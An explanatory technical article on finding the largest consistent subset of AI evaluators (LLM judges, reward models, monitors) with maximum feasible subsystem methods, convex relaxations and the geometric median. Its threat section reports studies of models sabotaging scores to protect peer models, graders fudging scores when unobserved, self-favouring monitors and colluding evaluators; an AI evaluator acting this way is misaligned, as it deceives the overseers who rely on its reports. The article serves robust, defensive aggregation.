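# Finding the largest consistent subset of AI evaluators: maximum feasible subsystem methods and untrusted judges

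## What problem does the largest consistent subset solve?

The largest consistent subset of a panel of AI evaluators is the largest group of them whose grades can all be correct at once. It matters when several AI systems grade the same material, their grades conflict, and nobody knows which of them to trust. Averaging all the grades includes the faulty ones. The alternative is to estimate the answer from the largest consistent subset alone. In optimisation, finding the largest subset of conflicting constraints that can all hold together is called the maximum feasible subsystem problem, or MaxFS.

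### Judges, reward models and monitors

Here, an evaluator is any AI system whose scores someone wants to combine with the scores of others. Many evaluators are LLM judges, which are large language models (LLMs) that read one answer, or two side by side, and write a score or a verdict. A reward model is typically an LLM modified to output a single score per response instead of text (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026). Developers use those scores to train other models. A monitor watches an AI agent at work. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a March 2026 post by an OpenAI staff member, describes a monitor that receives everything a coding agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. Human reviewers look at the more severe cases within 30 minutes.

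People combine evaluators because each has its own biases. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that respond to computer break-ins, averages the scores of three judges because the GPT judge marks more strictly than the Claude and Gemini judges. An OpenAI staff member, replying to a reader who worried that the latest model might not report on itself, said that OpenAI runs several monitors, including older models, over each agent's record. The usual reasoning, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes it, is that models from different providers, trained on different data, should make different errors, so a majority vote ought to be robust.

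*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a study of panels of LLM judges, shows that if the judges' errors are independent and centred on the truth, the expected squared error of their mean is inversely proportional to the number of judges. Many actual errors don't meet these conditions.

### How a report goes wrong

Some errors are accidental. Lukassen and colleagues sent the same pairs of answers twice to five LLM judges from 2026, and on a set of real user questions the judges repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts. Another kind of accident can happen after the judge has finished, when a program called a parser extracts the score from the judge's text. If the text is malformed, the parser may enter zeros instead. Across the 13 judges that Acharya and colleagues ran, this happened in 0.6% of cases on one dataset and 3.4% on another, but for the smallest judge it happened on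 33% of the multilingual prompts. The zeros occur unpredictably, but averaging does not cancel them because they always lower the score.

A biased evaluator repeatedly errs in the same direction. The common biases have changed somewhat with newer models. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the order of two answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts, beyond chance, for the two judges from 2024, and at most 6% for any judge from 2026. An emotional tone or an invented citation still sways the newer judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also found several biases in Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong reward model. Sometimes the bias is only a tendency to score high or low. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored about 450 transcripts from 1 to 5. Claude's average was 4.06 and GPT's was 3.43, although the two largely agreed on which responses were better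 (a correlation of 0.77).

Whoever controls the text that an evaluator reads can exploit its weaknesses. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, kept the graded responses the same and varied one sentence in the instructions to three judge models. The judges became more lenient when that sentence said that low scores would lead to the graded model being retrained or decommissioned. In the worst case, their detection of unsafe content fell by 30%.

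Colluding evaluators go further and coordinate their reports to agree on a false answer. Researchers have seen something close to this. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, found that every model it tested acted to protect another model without being told to, sometimes by deliberately introducing errors. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a model assigned to grade its peers sometimes pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were watching and fudged the scores when it thought they were not. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) documents a milder but related bias in monitors, which rate an action more favourably when they recognise it as their own. The cause is probably different, but the scores are distorted in a similar way.

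This can happen without evaluators exchanging messages. Two models that are equally lenient towards the same peer, or equally biased towards a certain tone, will give matching wrong scores. Matching errors are worse for a method that looks for agreement than wrong scores scattered over the whole scale.

### The linear model

Let k evaluators assess n unknown qualities, which form the vector x = (x_1, …, x_n). The qualities might belong to n different responses, or to one response on n attributes such as accuracy and clarity. Evaluator i returns m numbers, the vector b_i. A known matrix A_i, with m rows and n columns, describes the questions to evaluator i: each row gives the combination of qualities that one of the m numbers should equal. If evaluator i reports correctly, then

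b_i = A_i x.

Whoever combines the scores knows every b_i and every A_i, but neither x nor the list of evaluators for which the equation holds.

In the simplest case, every evaluator scores every item. Then m = n and A_i is the identity matrix, so each report b_i is a complete proposal for x. The largest consistent subset is the largest group of evaluators with identical reports, which is easy to find by counting how often each report occurs.

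Panels often divide the work, so each evaluator scores only some items. A_i then contains only the rows of the identity matrix for those items. With four responses, an evaluator that scores the first and third has the rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Its report doesn't determine x_2 or x_4, so infinitely many values of x satisfy it. Two evaluators contradict each other only if they give different scores to the same item, and any group in which no two members contradict each other fits a common x.

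Evaluators can also report how much better one response is than another. The row for x_1 − x_3 is (1, 0, −1, 0). Reward models rest on comparisons of this kind, which a statistical model turns into scores. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces that model to Bradley and Terry (1952). If an evaluator reports only which response is better, the result is an inequality instead of an equation, which MaxFS also covers. Differences remove any constant offset, so an evaluator that adds 0.6 to every score reports the same differences as one that adds nothing. However, they determine x only up to an added constant, so one quality has to serve as the zero point, and n then counts the remaining qualities.

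For any candidate answer x, the residual of evaluator i is r_i = b_i − A_i x, the difference between what it reported and what it should have reported if x were correct. The evaluator is consistent with x if all m entries of the residual are zero. A consistent subset is a group of evaluators that are all consistent with the same x, and the goal is to find an x that makes this group as large as possible. This problem is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method solves every instance.

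We count evaluators rather than equations, so a single wrong number among the m in a report disqualifies the whole report. Real scores seldom match to the last decimal, so in practice we allow a tolerance, a distance within which a report still counts as consistent. The examples below use the exact version because it is easier to follow.

### Five scores for one response

Suppose five evaluators score a single response from 1 to 10 and report 7, 7, 7, 1 and 3. The mean is 5, which matches none of the scores and leaves residuals of 2, 2, 2, −4 and −2. An estimate of 7 matches three scores and leaves residuals of 0, 0, 0, −6 and −4. No other value matches three, so the largest consistent subset is the three scores of 7, and the estimate is 7.

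The median is also 7. With one unknown, the two rules must agree whenever more than half of the evaluators report exactly the same value, because the middle value is then the one they share. (The geometric median behaves similarly for vectors of scores.) The rules can differ when the consistent group is a minority. For reports of 7, 7, 1, 3 and 4, the largest consistent subset is {7, 7}, while the median is 4.

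The same example fixes the notation.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| k | number of evaluators | 5 |
| s | number of consistent evaluators | 3 |
| q = k − s | number of bad evaluators | 2 |
| m | scores per evaluator | 1 |
| n | number of unknowns | 1 |
| β = s/k | consistent fraction | 0.6 |
| ρ = 1 − β | bad fraction | 0.4 |
| γ = n/(km) | unknowns per reported score | 0.2 |

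When the ratio γ is small, the panel reports many scores for each unknown, so a false score has more chances to contradict the others.

With a single unknown, the largest consistent subset is just the most popular score. The linear model earns its keep when the evaluators answer different questions. Take three responses, set x_1 = 0 as the zero point, and let five evaluators report one difference each:

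| Evaluator | Difference | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x_2 − x_1 | 2 |
| 2 | x_3 − x_2 | 3 |
| 3 | x_3 − x_1 | 5 |
| 4 | x_3 − x_1 | 1 |
| 5 | x_2 − x_1 | 4 |

Voting on each difference separately ends in ties, because evaluators 1 and 5 disagree about x_2 − x_1, and evaluators 3 and 4 disagree about x_3 − x_1. Considering the equations together breaks the ties. Since 2 + 3 = 5, the answer x = (0, 2, 5) satisfies evaluators 1, 2 and 3, and every other answer satisfies at most two evaluators. Checking evaluators two at a time is not enough either, because 1, 2 and 4 are compatible in pairs but not all together.

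Here β is again 0.6, but γ has doubled to 0.4, and the result is more fragile. If evaluator 4 had reported 7 instead of 1, the false answer (0, 4, 7) would have satisfied three evaluators (2, 4 and 5), as many as the true answer does, and there would be no way to tell from the reports which answer was true.

### From sensor networks to AI panels

The formulation comes from signal processing. *Selecting Reliable Sensors via Convex Optimization*, a 2010 conference paper by Kekatos and Giannakis, set it up for networks of inexpensive sensors. Their *From Sparse Signals to Sparse Residuals for Robust Sensing* (2010, journal version July 2011) treated it at length. In their setting, a fusion centre, perhaps a drone, collects readings from k sensors. The unknown x could be an image of a scene or the parameters that describe how a chemical spreads, and A_i includes the field of view and calibration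 of sensor i. Some sensors break, lose their radio link or have their view blocked by an obstacle, and someone may jam them. Kekatos and Giannakis therefore argued that the centre should identify and discard the unreliable sensors rather than simply aggregate everything it receives.

Robust regression, the older statistical remedy for outliers, treats every equation separately. Kekatos and Giannakis kept each sensor's equations together, so that a sensor is accepted or rejected as a whole. They set aside the case m ≥ n, in which the readings of one working sensor already determine x, and concentrated on m < n, where no single sensor can. A panel in which every judge scores every item falls in the first, easier case, but partial scoring or pairwise differences usually put a panel in the harder one.

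When the method is applied to AI, bad evaluators take the place of unreliable sensors, and some of the failures correspond fairly well. A parser that enters zeros resembles a dead device, and a planted sentence resembles jamming. A working sensor can also fail by observing the wrong scene, so that it measures x′ instead of x. A judge that responds to tone when it should respond to accuracy fails in much the same way, and several such judges can agree perfectly with one another while all measuring x′.

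However, this analogy relies on assumptions that need testing on AI evaluators. One is that the same evaluators are bad on every item. A broken sensor is plausibly wrong in all its readings, whereas Acharya and colleagues model judges that fail at random on each prompt. A judge that fails independently on 3.4% of items has about a 3% chance of getting through 100 items without a failure, so over a long list hardly any evaluator stays strictly consistent, even if each is nearly always right. One can solve the problem item by item instead, but that ignores evidence from each evaluator's record on other items. Lukassen and colleagues also found that failures depend heavily on the item. When they rewrote answers in an emotional tone, the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in which of the LLM judges' verdicts flipped. Some rewrites flipped almost every judge's verdict, and others almost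 none.

The other assumption is that reliable evaluators agree because they are right. This is reasonable for sensors with continuous readings, since independent faults almost never produce the same number. But on a five-point scale, two evaluators that pick at random match one time in five. Evaluators that share a bias match even more often. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that its panel carried only about two independent votes. Suppose the three 7s in the five-score example came from models that all overrate a cheerful tone, and the response deserved a 3. The method would then keep the three 7s and discard the other two scores, including the correct 3.

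## How hard is it to find the largest consistent subset exactly?

Finding the largest consistent subset is easy for a panel of a dozen evaluators, because a computer can try every subset. For thousands of judgments that depend on one another, no known method is both fast and always right, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Even then, a computer can often find a good answer quickly, but proving that no larger consistent subset exists takes much longer.

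### Keeping constraints and deleting them

In MaxFS with equations, we are given k equations in n unknowns that cannot all hold, and the goal is to find an x that satisfies as many of them as possible. MaxFS with inequalities has the same goal for requirements such as x_1 − x_3 ≥ 1, which could record a verdict that response 1 is clearly better than response 3. *A Subgradient-Based Approach for Finding the Maximum Feasible Subsystem* (Ye and Pong, 2018) uses a more general version that also covers whole evaluators. Each report defines the set of answers x that fit it, and the task is to find an x that lies in as many of these sets as possible.

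Software for inequalities can also handle equations. The equation x = 7 is equivalent to the two inequalities x ≤ 7 and x ≥ 7. Every x satisfies at least one of them, and only x = 7 satisfies both. An answer that fits s of k equations therefore satisfies k + s of the 2k inequalities (Pfetsch, 2005, *Branch-And-Cut for the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem*).

The complementary problem is to delete as few constraints as possible so that the rest are consistent. An exact solution to either problem solves the other, since keeping s of the k constraints means deleting q = k − s. But an approximation can be good for one problem and poor for the other. If the best answer keeps 990 of 1,000 judgments and a method keeps 980, the method keeps about 99% of the possible number but deletes 20 judgments, twice as many as necessary.

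### Minimal conflicts

An irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS) is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, but can once any one of them is removed. When the constraints are verdicts about which of two responses is better, an IIS is a cycle, such as A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

In the previous section's example with three responses, x_1 = 0 and evaluators 1 to 5 reported x_2 = 2, x_3 − x_2 = 3, x_3 = 5, x_3 = 1 and x_2 = 4. The five IISs, or minimal conflicts, are {1, 5}, {3, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 5}. A consistent subset must leave out at least one member of each. Since {1, 5} and {3, 4} share no member, at least two evaluators must be removed. Removing 4 and 5 breaks all five conflicts, and no other pair does. This proves that {1, 2, 3} is the largest consistent subset, with no need to check all 32 subsets.

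MaxFS thus becomes the covering problem of choosing the fewest constraints that include at least one from every IIS. *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs* (Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter, 2002) notes that an IIS has at most n + 1 members. But there can be exponentially many IISs. Pfetsch generated random systems with five unknowns and counted 1,986 IISs among 30 inequalities and 1,818,718 among 70.

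### What the hardness results rule out

*The complexity and approximability of finding maximum feasible subsystems of linear relations* (Amaldi and Kann, 1995) showed that MaxFS is NP-hard for equations and for inequalities, even if every coefficient is 1 or −1. A method that solved every instance in polynomial time would therefore mean that P = NP.

Approximation methods offer only limited guarantees. For inequalities, a simple method always satisfies at least half as many as the best answer does. For example, suppose the inequalities are verdicts about which of two responses is better. Given any ranking without ties, each verdict agrees with either the ranking or its reverse, so one of the two satisfies at least half the verdicts. This is a poor guarantee for someone trying to find the faulty judges. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method gets arbitrarily close to the optimum on every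 instance.

The problem is harder to approximate for equations than for inequalities. Amaldi and Kann showed that, for some fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time method always comes within a factor of k^ε of the best answer unless P = NP, so the best possible guarantee gets worse as the system grows. Rewriting each equation as a pair of inequalities does not help, because every x already satisfies at least one inequality in each pair. For the deletion problem, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a constant factor, under the same assumption.

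These results concern single constraints, whereas an evaluator contributes a block of m equations that must be kept or dropped together. Kekatos and Giannakis extend the hardness result to blocks with a short reduction, which takes any k equations and creates one evaluator for each. The first of the evaluator's m rows is the equation itself. The other m − 1 rows are 0 = 0, which always holds, so the evaluator is consistent exactly when its equation is satisfied. A fast algorithm for finding the largest consistent group of evaluators would therefore also solve the original problem quickly. These evaluators are artificial, and the proof shows only that hard panels exist, not that a typical panel is hard.

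*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, needs exponential time. The results above still hold, because NP-hardness never depended on the hypothesis, and whether P equals NP remains open. But some published lower bounds on running times did assume it, such as bounds that rule out any method much faster than trying all subsets, and these are no longer supported.

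### Methods that can prove the optimum

The most direct method is enumeration. As Kekatos and Giannakis describe it, the method tests whether all k evaluators are consistent, then every group of k − 1, then every group of k − 2, and so on, stopping at the first group that passes. Each test is quick because it only checks whether a system of linear equations has a solution, but there can be too many groups to test.

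Mixed-integer programming leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. Amaldi, Bruglieri and Casale, in *A Two-Phase Relaxation-Based Heuristic for the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem*, write out the standard form for inequalities. Each constraint a_i x ≥ b_i gets a switch y_i, which is 0 or 1, and becomes

a_i x + M(1 − y_i) ≥ b_i,

where M is a large constant. If y_i = 1, the constraint applies as before. If y_i = 0, the added M is so large that the constraint no longer restricts x. The solver maximises the sum of the switches. For a whole evaluator, one switch can control all m of its equations.

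M must be large enough to switch off any score, but a larger M gives a looser upper bound. To get that bound, the solver lets the switches take fractional values. Take the five scores 7, 7, 7, 1 and 3. A score that differs from x by d can have a switch as high as 1 − d/M, so the best total is 5 − 10/M, which occurs at x = 7. With M = 1,000 this is 4.99, which does not rule out four consistent scores. With M = 9, the widest possible gap on a scale from 1 to 10, it is 3.89. This rules out four, and the three 7s are consistent, so three is the maximum and the search ends. With M = 5, the solver could not choose x = 7, because the score of 1 is 6 away and could not be switched off. When the unknowns have no natural limits, a safe M may have to be enormous, which also makes rounding errors a problem. Amaldi, Bruglieri and Casale gave a commercial solver nine classification problems in this form,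 and it solved three of them to optimality within 10,000 seconds.

Branch-and-cut avoids M by working with the covering problem. Pfetsch's program starts with a few IISs and finds the smallest set of constraints that covers them, again allowing fractions. It then searches for an IIS that this solution does not cover, adds it to the list and solves again. When this stops helping, the program splits the problem in two, deleting a chosen constraint in one branch and keeping it in the other. It abandons any branch that cannot beat the best solution found so far.

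Finding a new conflict takes little computation once a set of deletions has been proposed. If the remaining constraints still contradict one another, linear programming finds weights that combine some of them into an impossible statement. In the example, adding reports 1 and 2 and subtracting report 4 gives 0 on the left and 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 on the right, so {1, 2, 4} is an IIS. The program can therefore work without the full list, and on the random system with 1,818,718 IISs, it generated 2,767.

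### Methods that only search

The optimisation researcher John Chinneck developed heuristics that delete one constraint at a time. *Faster Maximum Feasible Subsystem Solutions for Dense Constraint Matrices* (Fakhar Firouzeh, Chinneck and Rajan, 2021) describes the procedure. Each constraint gets an elastic variable, a nonnegative quantity that measures how far the constraint is violated, and a linear program finds the x with the smallest total violation Z. The algorithm then removes each candidate constraint in turn, solves again and puts it back. It permanently deletes the one whose removal reduced Z most, because removing a constraint involved in many conflicts should produce a large drop. It repeats these steps until Z = 0.

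In the example, Z starts at 6. Removing evaluator 4 lowers it to 2, removing evaluator 5 lowers it to 4, and removing any other evaluator leaves it at 6, so the method removes evaluator 4 first. Removing evaluator 5 next lowers Z to 0 and leaves the correct group, {1, 2, 3}. For single equations, Z is the total size of the residuals, the quantity that the convex relaxation minimises.

Solving a linear program for every candidate is slow. Fakhar Firouzeh and colleagues sped up the procedure by deleting several similarly ranked constraints at once. Across 20 classification problems, this cut the running time by 95% on average compared with testing every candidate. On one problem with 1,151 data points, the number of linear programs dropped from 4,723 to 16, and the share of points correctly classified fell only slightly, from 79.1% to 78.6%.

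Computer vision researchers use the term "consensus maximisation" for finding the largest group that agrees within a tolerance. Chin, Cai and Neumann (2018) proved in *Robust Fitting in Computer Vision* that this problem too is intractable in general. The usual tool is RANSAC (random sample consensus), which Fischler and Bolles published in 1981. It draws just enough reports at random to determine x, solves for x, and counts how many of the other reports agree. After many draws, it returns the x that the most reports agree with.

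RANSAC succeeds if at least one draw contains only consistent evaluators. If it takes g evaluators to determine x, each draw has roughly a β^g chance of this, where β is the fraction of evaluators that are consistent. With β = 0.6 and g = 2, eleven draws give a 99% chance of success. Reaching the same chance takes about 760 draws with g = 10 and about 570 billion with g = 50. A lower β also increases the number of draws needed. *Global Truncated Loss Minimization for Robust and Threshold-Resilient Geometric Estimation* (2026) reports that even improved variants of RANSAC lack robustness when more than 90% of the data are outliers. *Robust Fitting on a Gate Quantum Computer* (2024) notes that RANSAC also provides no proof that its answer is the best.

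### How the methods compare in practice

Pfetsch tested branch-and-cut on 12 classification problems, mostly medical and biological data. Each data point belongs to one of two classes and contributes one inequality, requiring the point to lie on the correct side of a dividing plane. Deleting an inequality means accepting that the plane misclassifies that point. The program had five hours per problem on a 2005 desktop computer. It solved seven of the 12, six of them in under a minute. The table shows a selection of the results, with those of Chinneck's heuristic where Pfetsch lists them.

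| Data set | Inequalities | Fewest deletions found by branch-and-cut | Proven lower bound | Time | Deletions by Chinneck's heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 683 | 11 | 11 | 2 seconds | 11 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 958 | 86 | 86 | 89 minutes | not given |
| Glass | 214 | 36 | 33 | 5 hours (limit) | 39 |
| Breast cancer prognosis | 194 | 13 | 9 | 5 hours (limit) | 10 |
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 148 | 76 | 5 hours (limit) | 148 |

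The number of inequalities was a poor guide to difficulty. The program solved a problem with 683 inequalities in two seconds but could not finish one with 194, although the smaller problem had more attributes (32 against 9). The heuristic, which usually took a few minutes, found the optimum on all five solved problems for which Pfetsch lists its result. On the unsolved problems, it did better than branch-and-cut once, worse once and equally well twice. For Pima diabetes, both methods found a solution with 148 deletions, but after five hours branch-and-cut had not ruled out one with 76.

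Computers and solvers have improved a lot since 2005, but proofs of optimality still take a lot of computation. *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti, 2026) addresses the related problem of finding the smallest conflict when some unknowns must be whole numbers. Its branch-and-cut method closed the gap between the lower and upper bounds on about half of 30 test instances with at most 1,000 removable elements.

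### Whole evaluators and separate judgments

A panel is far smaller than any of these test problems. The 13 judges that Acharya and colleagues ran have 2^13 = 8,192 subsets. If ten of them are consistent, testing subsets from the largest down takes at most 378 tests. If each judge scores every response, comparing each report with the other 12 is enough. At this scale there is no computational reason to accept an approximation, even though the general problem is NP-hard. Enumeration becomes impractical for larger panels. For example, 50 evaluators have about 10^15 subsets, which would take 36 years to test at a million per second.

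There are far more subsets to consider if each judgment can be kept or dropped separately, which makes sense when a judge is reliable on most items and fails on a few. Thirteen judges with 100 judgments each produce 1,300 constraints and about 10^391 subsets. The problem is still easy if every judgment is a direct score for one response, because it then splits into 100 separate counts, one per response. It is hard when comparisons link the responses, because a decision about one judgment then affects which others can be kept.

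Comparisons are easier to handle, however, because each reported score difference involves only two unknowns. *Almost Consistent Systems of Linear Equations* (Dabrowski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact algorithm for such equations. Its running time grows steeply with the number of equations deleted but only polynomially with the size of the system, so thousands of comparisons with a few errors may be manageable. With three or more unknowns per equation, the problem is W[1]-hard, which is evidence that no such algorithm exists. That evidence is weaker than it was, because the Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of the main reasons for believing that W[1]-hard problems have no such algorithms.

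Beyond that, one generally has to accept a good answer without proof that it is the largest. In *A Randomized Algorithm for the MaxFS Problem*, Amaldi, Belotti and Hauser tested their randomised method on a system of 250,233 inequalities in 150 unknowns from protein-folding research. It satisfied all but eight of the inequalities in 93 seconds. A commercial solver using the large constant M found no feasible solution within its two-hour limit.

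## How does the convex relaxation replace counting with distances?

The exact problem is to find the answer x that contradicts the fewest evaluators' reports. The convex relaxation instead minimises the total distance between x and the reports, which a computer can do quickly even for thousands of evaluators. The two problems often have the same solution, because minimising a sum of distances tends to make some of them exactly zero.

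### From a count to a sum

Kekatos and Giannakis write the exact problem with one extra number per evaluator, t_i, which is an upper limit on the length of that evaluator's residual:

minimise the number of nonzero t_i, subject to ‖b_i − A_i x‖ ≤ t_i for every i.

The double bars denote straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If evaluator i is consistent with x, t_i can be 0. Otherwise t_i must be positive, which adds 1 to the count. The smallest possible count is the number of evaluators outside the largest consistent subset.

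The constraints are easy to handle because they are convex, meaning that if two choices of x and t satisfy them, so does every point on the line segment between them. The count makes the problem hard. It jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as t_i is nonzero and then stays flat, so a residual of 0.1 adds as much to the count as a residual of 6, and a small change in x usually doesn't show which direction would reduce the count.

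The relaxation minimises the sum of the t_i (their l1 norm) instead of the number of nonzero ones. Suppose that no residual can be longer than 1. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph. If it also never exceeds the count, it is at most 0 at t = 0 and at most 1 at t = 1, so it is at most t in between. The function t is itself convex and never exceeds the count, so it is the largest such function, and in this sense the l1 norm is the closest convex substitute for the count. If residuals can be as long as R, the same argument gives t/R.

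With the count gone, each t_i can shrink to the length of the residual, and the problem becomes

minimise Σ ‖b_i − A_i x‖.

This sum-of-norms relaxation is a second-order cone program, which has a linear objective and constraints that bound the length of a vector by a linear expression. Standard software solves such programs efficiently, and because the problem is convex, any local minimum is also a global one.

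The total distance from x to the five scores 7, 7, 7, 1 and 3 is smallest at the correct answer, x = 7, where it is 10. At the mean of 5, it is 12. The same 10 appears in the previous section's bound of 5 − 10/M because, for single scores, letting the switches take fractional values amounts to minimising the sum of distances.

### Least squares and single equations

Least squares minimises the sum of the squared lengths. Kekatos and Giannakis point out that this too is a convex approximation of the count, though not the closest one. Squaring makes one large residual expensive and several small ones cheap, so least squares spreads the error of a bad report over everyone. The example with three responses and five reported differences shows the effect:

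| Evaluator | Residual under least squares, x = (0, 2.25, 3.75) | Residual under sum of norms, x = (0, 2, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.75 | −4 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 2 |

Under least squares, no residual is zero. Evaluator 2 is correct, but its residual is almost as large as that of evaluator 5, which is wrong.

In their conference paper, Kekatos and Giannakis relate the two methods by squaring the total distance, which gives the least-squares objective plus twice the product of the residual lengths for every pair of evaluators. A product is zero if either evaluator is consistent, so the extra term tends to be smaller for answers that concentrate the error in a few evaluators. With the five scores, the squares add up to 32 at the mean and 52 at 7, so least squares selects the mean. The doubled products add 112 at the mean but only 48 at 7, so the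 total distance is smaller at 7.

Another option is to add up the absolute errors of all km equations. This l1 norm over single equations resists outliers much better than least squares does, but it doesn't account for which evaluator made each report. Suppose three evaluators each score a response once and report 7, while two faulty evaluators each score it twice and report 1 both times. The l1 solution is 1, because there are four scores of 1 and only three of 7.

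In the sum-of-norms relaxation, a faulty evaluator's two errors form one residual of length √2 |x − 1|. Together the faulty evaluators have a weight of 2√2, or about 2.83, against 3 for the others, so the solution is 7. This protection is only partial, because if the faulty evaluators each gave three scores, their weight would be 2√3, or about 3.46, and the solution would be 1. Dividing each evaluator's equations by the square root of the number of scores it gave removes the advantage of giving more scores.

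### Medians as special cases

If each evaluator reports one number, the length of a residual is its absolute value, so the relaxation becomes l1 regression. This is the case in the example with reported differences, where the smallest total distance is 6 and only the correct answer, (0, 2, 5), achieves it.

Section 1 also considered a variant in which evaluator 4 reports 7 instead of 1, so that (0, 2, 5) and (0, 4, 7) each satisfy three evaluators. The total distance is 4 at both answers and at every point on the line between them, so a solver could return (0, 3, 6), which satisfies only evaluator 2. When the exact problem has a tie, the relaxation may therefore return a compromise that satisfies very few evaluators.

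If all the evaluators score a single quantity, the relaxation gives the median. Moving x to the right lengthens the distance to every score on its left and shortens the distance to every score on its right. The total distance therefore falls while more scores lie to the right than to the left, and stops falling at the middle score.

If every evaluator scores all n qualities, each A_i is the identity matrix and the relaxation gives the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the reports. Pierre de Fermat posed the problem of finding this point for three given points in the early 17th century. Acharya and colleagues propose replacing the mean with the geometric median on panels of LLM judges.

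Suppose five judges score a response for accuracy and clarity. Three report (3, 4), and a parser enters (0, 0) for the other two. The mean is (1.8, 2.4), which no judge gave. It is 2 away from (3, 4) and 3 away from (0, 0), so its total distance from the five scores is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. At (3, 4) the total is 2 × 5 = 10, the smallest possible, so (3, 4) is the geometric median.

*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes each report as pulling the estimate towards itself with a force of one unit, however far away it is. The geometric median is the point where these forces balance. A physical model uses a board with a hole at the position of each report. One string passes through each hole, with all the strings tied in a common knot above the board and equal weights hanging from them below. Without friction, the knot comes to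 rest at the geometric median.

Anywhere on the line between (0, 0) and (3, 4), three units of force pull towards (3, 4) and two pull the other way, so the estimate moves to (3, 4). It stays there because the two distant reports pull with a combined force of two, and the three reports at that point can resist a force of up to three. Moving the two bad reports to (−300, −400) would shift the mean to about (−118, −158). The geometric median would not move, because the pulls would have the same direction and strength.

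By the same balance, any report shared by more than half of the judges is the geometric median. For other matrices A_i, the pulls do not all have unit strength, so a majority is not always enough. The next section gives the conditions.

### Computing the geometric median

There is no simple general formula for the geometric median, but a short iteration approximates it. The Hungarian mathematician Endre Weiszfeld published it in 1937, at the age of 16, as a step in a proof. According to Beck and Sabach (2014), in *Weiszfeld’s Method*, at least three later papers reinvented it without knowing of his work. With equal weights for all evaluators, the method is as follows:

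1. Choose a starting point x that differs from every report, such as the mean.
2. Give each report the weight w_i = 1/‖b_i − x‖.
3. Replace x with the weighted average Σ w_i b_i / Σ w_i.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until x hardly changes.

At a minimum that doesn't coincide with any report, the unit vectors from x toward the reports, (b_i − x)/‖b_i − x‖, add up to zero. Treating the distances as fixed and solving for x gives the weighted average in step 3. But the distances change when x moves, so the method has to repeat the calculation.

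In the example, the mean is 2 away from the three good reports and 3 away from the two bad ones, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/3. The first step moves the estimate from (1.8, 2.4) to about (2.08, 2.77), and the second to about (2.31, 3.09). After 20 steps it is within about 0.001 of (3, 4).

Beck and Sabach show that the total distance never increases from one iteration to the next, and that the method converges to a minimum if no iteration lands exactly on a report. If one does, the distance to that report is zero and step 2 divides by zero. This matters for panels of evaluators because the answer we hope to find is one of the reports. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) avoids the problem by replacing any distance below a small constant with that constant, which keeps the weights finite.

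With a small panel, one can also check directly whether any report is a geometric median. Take the unit vectors pointing from a report to each of the reports elsewhere. The report is a geometric median exactly when the sum of these vectors has length no greater than the number of reports at that point. In the example, (3, 4) passes because the length is 2 and there are three reports at that point, while (0, 0) fails because the length is 3 and there are only two. A panel of 13 judges needs at most 13 checks, and if one passes, no iteration is needed.

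For general A_i, a similar method replaces the weighted average in step 3 with a weighted least-squares problem. Kekatos and Giannakis also point to general solvers for second-order cone programs and specialised algorithms for sums of norms.

### The errors as a sparse signal

Instead of looking for the answer x, one can look for the errors. Stack all the reports into one long vector b and all the matrices into one matrix A, so that the stacked residual is r = b − Ax. Now choose a matrix C for which CA = 0 and whose null space contains nothing beyond the vectors Ax. Multiplying by C removes x from the equation:

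Cr = Cb.

The right-hand side is known, and the unknown is now r. In the example with reported differences, A has five rows and two columns, and one possible C gives these three equations:

- r_1 + r_2 − r_3 = 0
- r_3 − r_4 = 4
- r_1 − r_5 = −2

Each equation checks whether some of the reports agree, and a nonzero right-hand side marks a conflict. The three equations in five unknowns have infinitely many solutions, but only r = (0, 0, 0, −4, 2) has two or fewer nonzero entries. This solution identifies evaluators 4 and 5 as the bad ones. Subtracting r from the reports gives a consistent system, which can be solved for x.

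Compressed sensing recovers sparse signals, meaning vectors with few nonzero entries, from fewer measurements than the signals have entries. Its standard method finds a signal with the smallest l1 norm among all those that fit the measurements. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, applied this to error correction, where a receiver has to reconstruct a message from a partly corrupted transmission. They showed that minimising the l1 norm of r subject to Cr = Cb is the same problem as l1 regression on x. The solutions of Cr = Cb are exactly the vectors of the form b − Ax, so both problems minimise the l1 norm over the same set.

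Kekatos and Giannakis extend the equivalence to evaluators that report several numbers. The residual then has k blocks of m entries, one block per evaluator, and is block-sparse because the blocks of consistent evaluators are entirely zero. Stojnic, Parvaresh and Hassibi (2008), in *On the reconstruction of block-sparse signals with an optimal number of measurements*, had already studied how to recover such signals by minimising the sum of the block lengths. They chose this sum over the l1 norm because the l1 norm doesn't take into account that nonzero entries occur together.

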